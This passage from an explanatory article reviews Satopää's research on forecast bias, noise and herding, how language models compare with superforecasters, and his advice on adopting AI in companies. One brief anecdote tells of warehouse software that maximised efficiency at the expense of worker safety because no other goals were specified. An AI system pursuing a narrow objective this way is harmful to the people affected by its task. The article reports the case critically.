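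The evidence for this motive is weak. Of the events that superforecasters gave an average probability below 5% five days before resolution, about 1% happened, compared with none for the trained teams. That 1% was probably only one or two events, and it is not obviously too high for forecasts somewhere below 5%. The explanation also conflicts with the model's assumption that forecasters are unaware of their bias, since people who exaggerate on purpose are aware of it.

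### What counts as noise

The project selected superforecasters for their low Brier scores. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that very noisy forecasters could not have qualified, so the superforecasters' low noise is unsurprising. Comparing them with trained teams therefore shows how the two groups differed, but not how much an elite team improves its members. This problem does not affect the results for training and teamwork, which the project assigned at random, and noise reduction was the largest contributor to improved accuracy there too.

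A more serious problem is that the model classifies overconfidence as noise. Satopää and colleagues use "bias" only for forecasts that are too high or too low on average. They justify this with earlier research showing that random errors make calibrated forecasts too extreme, so noise can produce overconfidence.

But overconfidence can also be systematic. Someone with information of 0.30 might make no random errors but always overreact, so that Z is 1.5 times what it should be. If the base rate is 50%, the model cannot distinguish this person from someone with information of 0.41 and noise of 0.15. It would overestimate the person's information and attribute noise to someone who is perfectly consistent.

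This makes the result for training less surprising. The tutorial warned people about overconfidence, and if they listened, much of the improvement would appear in the model as less noise. Lasting differences between people can also appear as noise. If half a group always forecasts too high and the other half too low, their biases can cancel out in the group's average. An organisation that wants to reduce noise would need to know whether it comes from opposite biases or shared overconfidence, because averaging several people's forecasts helps with the first but doesn't correct the second.

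"Noise" can also mean whatever a model fails to explain. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* warns that unless researchers identify the sources of noise, they will struggle to separate noise in people's judgments from noise that comes from the model. It also cites older research in which inconsistency usually limited people's judgment more than cognitive bias did, which supports the general finding.

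Satopää and colleagues reply that they cannot rule out misfit but think it unlikely to explain the same result across several treatments. They also tested the model on simulated data that broke some of its assumptions, and it still recovered the true values reasonably well. On the tournament data, versions of the model that left out either noise or bias predicted worse.

In a small experiment, they asked people to predict how computer programs would play repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. Some people saw more past rounds than others. Some saw records with random errors, and others saw records with errors that always turned cooperation into defection. The model correctly detected the extra information, the noise and the bias.

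These tests show that the method can work, but the fit to the tournament data was not especially close. With the published estimates, the formula for the expected Brier score gives about 0.20 for trained teams and 0.13 for superforecasters, while their actual scores were 0.14 and 0.08. The model gets the gap between the groups about right but predicts much lower accuracy for both than they achieved.

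One possible reason is that Satopää and colleagues changed forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 to 0.0001 and 0.9999. On the model's scale, 0.0001 is far from 0.01 (−3.7 compared with −2.3), but the difference hardly affects the Brier score. Some of the estimated noise may therefore have almost no effect on the score. The finding that noise reduction was the largest contributor seems more secure than the claim that removing all noise would halve the score.

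### Averages and prediction markets

In a 2023 study, Satopää and colleagues applied the model to methods of combining forecasts, treating each method as if it were another group of forecasters.

For forecasts made by untrained individuals 30 days before a question resolved, simple averaging improved the expected Brier score by about 0.05. Averaging reduced noise, which improved the score by about 0.07, but it also pulled forecasts towards 0.5 and discarded information, which worsened the score by about 0.02. Applying the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, Φ, to each forecast, averaging the results and converting the average back to a probability avoided most of that loss.

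Only about half of the improvement from Satopää's regularized aggregator came from reducing noise. With five forecasters, it was already as accurate as the best averaging method. For long-range forecasts, it gained more from reducing bias than from combining separate pieces of information. This complicates his explanation of why extremizing works. Forecasters overestimated the probability of changes from the status quo, so moving their average closer to 0 when it was below 0.5 partly corrected that bias, even if they all had the same evidence.

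The prediction markets improved accuracy in all three ways and did best among the methods that need no record of past performance, mainly because they drew out more information. But the comparison used only two markets from the tournament's second year. It had much less data on them than on the other methods, and their results varied more from day to day.

More elaborate methods did not always help. When a crowd came almost entirely from one team, the regularized aggregator did worse than averaging on the transformed scale because it counted some of the forecasters' noise as separate information. For superforecasters, simple averaging did about as well as any other method except close to the deadline. This fits with the earlier result that their average needed little extremizing.

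Satopää and colleagues therefore recommend adapting the forecasting process to how the forecasts will be combined. For distant events, about which people tend to be equally ignorant, an organisation could give everyone the base rate and then average their forecasts. Closer to the event, it could share the available evidence with all the forecasters before averaging, or use a method that can combine the different evidence they hold.

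### Financial analysts and language models

*Noise in Expectations* (2024) supports part of this pattern in a different field. It uses a different method to divide the accuracy of financial analysts' forecasts into information, bias and noise. As analysts forecast further ahead, noise and bias increased strongly, and the analysts' information advantage over statistical models quickly disappeared.

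In 2026 Satopää and Tetlock worked with three researchers from the company Lightning Rod Labs to apply the BIN model to language models. For *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), the team trained five copies of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events. They rewarded each copy using a different proper scoring rule, so in theory all five had the same incentive to report honest probabilities. They then collected five forecasts from each copy on each of 965 new questions.

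The original model had a Brier score of 0.186. The copy trained on the Brier score reached 0.165, as did the one trained on the logarithmic score, which punishes confident errors more severely. They improved in different ways:

| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 5.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Logarithmic score | 6.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% |

When the team trained each of these two versions three more times, the small differences in accuracy changed from run to run. The Brier version still had more information overall, and the logarithmic version had less noise and less bias. The team trained each of the other three versions only once, so their profiles are less certain.

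Reduced bias was clearly the largest contributor to the improvement in four of the five versions, whereas training had improved the human forecasters almost entirely by reducing noise. The two kinds of training have little in common, but the contrast shows that better forecasts do not always appear in the BIN model as a reduction in noise. Two of the model's creators took part, so this was not an independent test. The tournament analysis does not seem to have been independently replicated either, although the data and software are public.

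## Herding, human and machine forecasts, and advice on AI

### Why herding forecasts are too similar and too wide

Satopää's methods for combining forecasts assume that people report what they believe. Scoring rules such as the Brier score reward honesty, but professional forecasters may have other concerns. A financial analyst might work out the most accurate forecast, guess what colleagues will say, and then move towards them to avoid being "wrong alone", as Satopää put it to Thinkers50. This herding protects the analyst's job but makes the forecast less accurate.

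The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin published an influential model of herding in 2002. Each expert estimates an unknown quantity, such as next year's inflation, from a private piece of evidence x and a public piece of evidence y. Both contain random errors, and their precisions, τx and τy, are 1 divided by the variance of those errors. An honest expert averages x and y, weighting each by its precision. A herding expert minimises

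(1 − r) × forecasting error + r × distance from the other forecasts,

where r, from 0 to 1, is the level of herding. Everyone uses the public evidence, so an expert can get closer to the others by relying on it more. Herding experts therefore give it a weight of τy/((1 − r)τx + τy), when the right weight is τy/(τx + τy).

In Morris and Shin's model, each expert gives a single number. Satopää, Jia and Keppo (2023), in *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, extended the model to experts who each report a normal distribution, which shows both their best estimate and their uncertainty. The researchers measured error with the logarithmic score. They measured the distance between two experts by how much worse one expert's forecast would score than the other's if the other's were right.

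With these measures, a herding expert behaves as if the outcome will come from their own belief with probability 1 − r, and from a randomly chosen colleague's forecast with probability r. The expert doesn't know exactly what the colleagues will forecast, so they report a wider distribution to cover the possibilities.

For example, suppose an expert's private evidence points to 0 and the public evidence points to 1, with precisions of 1 and 0.5:

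| Level of herding (r) | Reported mean | Reported variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (honest) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

At r = 1, everyone reports the same forecast and nobody's private evidence affects it. No method of aggregation could then recover that evidence.

### Releasing public information

Morris and Shin's best-known result is that publishing more information can make herding experts less accurate. Suppose r is 0.75 and the private evidence has a precision of 1. With no public evidence, the expected squared error of an expert's estimate is 1. Adding weak public evidence, with a precision of 0.1, lowers the error to 0.91 for honest experts but raises it to 1.33 for herding experts, because they rely on the weak evidence far too much.

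Satopää and his co-authors found that this problem disappears when one scores the whole distribution. In the same example, the new evidence reduces the average reported variance from 7 to 4.4. That is still much too large, but the improvement outweighs the damage to the mean. They proved that better information improves the typical score when herding is very weak or very strong, or when one kind of evidence is much more precise than the other, and their numerical results suggest that it always does.

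A central bank that surveys experts therefore has less reason to withhold information if it asks for distributions and uses them in full. But the means of these distributions are the same as in Morris and Shin's model, so anyone who uses only the experts' best estimates still faces the original problem.

### Measuring herding in surveys

Distributions also make herding easier to detect. If each expert gives only one number, infinitely many combinations of herding and information can explain the answers. In the model, honest experts all report the same variance, but herding experts report more variance the further their estimate is from the public evidence. Satopää and colleagues use this pattern to estimate r.

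Forecasts of a single outcome are consistent with two levels of herding. In one simulation, a herding level of 10% fitted the forecasts as well as a level of about 31% combined with more precise private evidence. Forecasts of several outcomes can show which level is correct if herding is equally strong for all the outcomes but the amount of information differs between them.

They applied the method to surveys of professional forecasters by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The European data covered inflation, economic growth and unemployment from 1999 to 2019, with about 40 forecasts per outcome. On average, the experts put about 19% of their effort into making their forecasts similar, according to *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*. Herding rose until 2007, fell sharply during the financial crisis and rose again until 2019. It was lower and steadier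 for forecasts four or five years ahead.

The 19% is the value of r, so it does not mean that experts moved their forecasts 19% of the way to the consensus. If the public and private evidence were equally precise, herding at this level would raise the weight on the public evidence only from 50% to 55%.

The evidence for herding was stronger in some surveys than in others. The researchers tested whether their model predicted forecasts left out of the fitting better than a version without herding. It did so in 45% of the 471 European forecasting tasks and 57% of the 232 American ones, but in 79% of the European tasks with an estimated herding level above 0.3.

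The model also assumes that everyone has seen the same public evidence. An expert who missed a recent announcement would be less certain and, on average, make a forecast further from it, which would appear as herding in the model.

*Bayesian herd detection for dynamic data* (Keppo and Satopää, 2024) deals with quantities that change while people are forecasting them. Its framework allows for trends, seasons and sudden shocks, and for forecasters who receive partly overlapping streams of information. Using surveys of share-price forecasts, Keppo and Satopää estimated that forecasters put 37% of their effort into making their forecasts similar. Herding again fell substantially during the financial crisis and rose afterwards. The two percentages come from different models and groups of people, so they don't show that share-price forecasters herd twice as much as economists.

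In 2024 Satopää told Thinkers50 that he was writing a paper about crowds in which some people herd and others exaggerate their differences to stand out. He and his co-authors had noticed that some researchers reported herding in a data set where others reported the opposite, and both could be right if the crowd was mixed. His example was a company where junior staff stay close to the consensus while senior colleagues are more controversial. A single estimate of r for such a group could be close to zero even if hardly anyone reported honestly.

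### The clinical-trial "sandwich"

People can also stay too close to a machine's forecast. Satopää described an example from a project with a large pharmaceutical company, which he did not name. The company wanted better forecasts of whether its drugs would succeed in clinical trials, so that it could stop unpromising ones before spending more on them. He and his co-authors arranged the forecasting in three layers:

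1. A machine gives a starting probability, which can be as simple as the success rate of similar drugs in past trials.
2. Experts change this probability in light of what they know about the particular drug.
3. A second machine corrects systematic errors in the experts' changes.

The experts' forecasts were extremely well calibrated overall, so at first the second machine seemed to have nothing to correct. Satopää recalled his "desperation" at the thought that the work might not yield a research paper. But when the researchers split the data by trial phase, they found that experts changed the first machine's forecast too little in the later phases. Those trials are the largest and most expensive, and he suspected that experts facing a decision worth hundreds of millions found it safer to leave the forecast unchanged.

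For example, suppose the machine's initial forecast is 0.50 and an expert raises it to 0.60. If past trials show that experts in that phase move only half as far as they should on the log-odds scale, the second machine would double the expert's adjustment and output 0.69. This correction is a form of extremizing that starts from the base rate.

Satopää said the correction improved the forecasts "quite a bit", but he gave no figures, and no paper on the project seems to have appeared. His account is therefore the only source for the size of the improvement, the number of trials and the reason for the experts' caution.

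### Language models against human forecasters

In the same interview, Satopää said language models might one day forecast one-off events better than people, but "we're not quite there yet." He thought people still had an advantage because they could use a lifetime's experience of cause and effect to bring together context from seemingly unrelated areas. Machines could process much more data, often with less bias and noise. He favoured combining the two for the near future.

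He was right about the models of the time, at least when used individually. On ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, the public's median forecast still beat every language model in 2024. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that by 2025 the public had fallen to 22nd place. The best model, GPT-4.5, was still less accurate than superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 compared with their 0.081. Models were already doing better when combined. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Predict the Future?*, Tetlock and his co-authors found that the combined forecasts of several models could match those of a human crowd.

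The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern the kind of one-off event Satopää had in mind.

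Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes this comparison. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but some of its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly working alone and with little updating, and the institute had to extrapolate statistically to compare them with newer systems. (The institute acknowledges that this gets less reliable over time.)

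Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and nobody has established how much the newer systems rely on market prices. Copying would matter little to someone who only wants an accurate forecast of an event that already has a market, but a great deal to a company asking about its own product launch, which has no market price.

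Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running regular contests between AI systems and its professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals beat every individual bot.

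de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, also changed his mind. The previous year he had written that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and now he thinks they are close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but his change of view fits the Metaculus results. Satopää's 2024 assessment is therefore out of date. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as elite human forecasters, though neither contest shows that they are better.

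### Whether people still add anything

Combining human and machine forecasts can help even when both are equally accurate, provided they draw on different information. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, found that language-model assistants made people's forecasts more accurate. An organisation that already has a good model needs to know instead whether adding people improves on the model alone.

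Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and language models which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The projects were still collecting funds, so nobody could look up the answers. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, making 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers divided up the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects.

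The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordered 79% of the pairs correctly. The best investor ordered 67% correctly, and the managers' combined ranking was right for 56%, which was not significantly better than guessing. No combination of people and models beat Gemini alone. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes an "augmentation trap", in which human judgment lowered accuracy because it added noise.

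Gemini is a demanding standard because the researchers identified it as the best of 19 models only after seeing the results. An organisation would have to choose a model beforehand, and reputation would not have been a reliable guide, because the Claude models did well on most common benchmarks but ranked near the bottom here. With only 30 projects, the difference in rank correlation between Gemini and the best investor also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063).

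More importantly for Satopää's argument, everyone saw the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words. He expected people to contribute context that the machine lacked, but this design gave them little chance to. In his partial information framework, the managers had almost no separate evidence, so combining their judgments with a model's would mostly add noise. The drug company's experts, by contrast, knew things about each drug that were not in the base rate.

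The Kickstarter result is therefore good evidence against routinely adding a human opinion to a machine's forecast, but weak evidence against hybrids in which people have information of their own. Those hybrids still need a way to decide how much weight to give each person's change. The final layer of Satopää's sandwich does this if there are enough past forecasts to learn from. Who the people are may matter too. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) reports a pilot study on the prediction market Polymarket in which the value of working with AI depended on a measurable form of human capital.

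### Advice to companies and boards

Satopää's recent articles for managers address a different problem, getting an organisation to use AI at all. He wrote *AI Transformation Is Not About Tech* for INSEAD Knowledge with Benedetto Conversano, an adviser on business technology. They argue that employees often attend the training, agree in meetings and then return to their old habits, because AI threatens their sense of what they contribute. So they advise leaders to teach people what AI can do, explain why the company wants it, and let employees redesign their own roles.

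One of their examples is a large European consumer-goods company that was introducing a new enterprise system. Normally, hundreds of employees would have spent months checking it by running thousands of simulated workflows. Senior leaders asked whether AI could help, and employees tried using it to simulate test cases, spot anomalies and decide what to check first. The article reports that this sped up the introduction.

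In December 2025 Satopää and Conversano took part in INSEAD's webinar *Winning with AI* with Benjamin Haddad, a managing director at the consulting firm Accenture. The three then wrote *The AI Clarity Gap* for INSEAD Knowledge. *The AI Clarity Gap* explains why successful pilot projects often fail to spread through a company. Pilots use tidy data, enthusiastic users and simplified processes. One financial institution built an accurate credit-scoring model but discovered at launch that 30% of customer records lacked key fields.

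Workflows cause similar trouble. In a merger of two banks, one bank used formal approval chains, while three senior executives made decisions informally at the other. An AI system designed around the official process ran into difficulty within days. In a third case, a consumer-goods company's software maximised warehouse efficiency at the expense of safety and team cohesion, because nobody had specified any other goals. Satopää and his co-authors recommend finding out how people really make decisions before designing a system, stating what it should optimise and what it must not sacrifice, and making named people responsible for important data.

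The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is a set of anecdotes, mostly about unnamed companies. The articles don't report how many projects fail for each reason or compare companies that followed the advice with others that did not. They support the claim that organisational problems can stop a good model from being useful, but not the stronger claim that AI "rarely fails because of the algorithm". Organisational and technical problems also overlap, since a credit model that cannot handle missing fields has a technical weakness as well as a data problem.

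In *A Revolution in Governance*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, Satopää, Evgeniou, Nathanial and Van der Heyden argue that AI will help company directors without replacing them. Directors meet only a few times a year and get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee. AI could summarise financial figures, regulatory findings and employee feedback, suggest questions for executives, and provide forecasts and risk assessments between meetings. It could also monitor meetings for tension or fatigue and identify patterns of deference, for example when a former chief executive chairs the board. Satopää and his co-authors think AI cannot directly supply a sense of purpose or moral integrity.

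This would help less if executives choose what goes into the system, because a better summary will not restore what they left out. Independent sources would give directors evidence that the executives had not selected. The article does not test whether boards with AI make better decisions, and it ends by advertising an INSEAD course on the subject.

According to his INSEAD Knowledge profile, Satopää now studies the collective intelligence of people and AI, including projects that use AI for experimental design, conflict resolution and synthetic personas (simulated people). He does not yet seem to have published a paper on the personas or conflict resolution.
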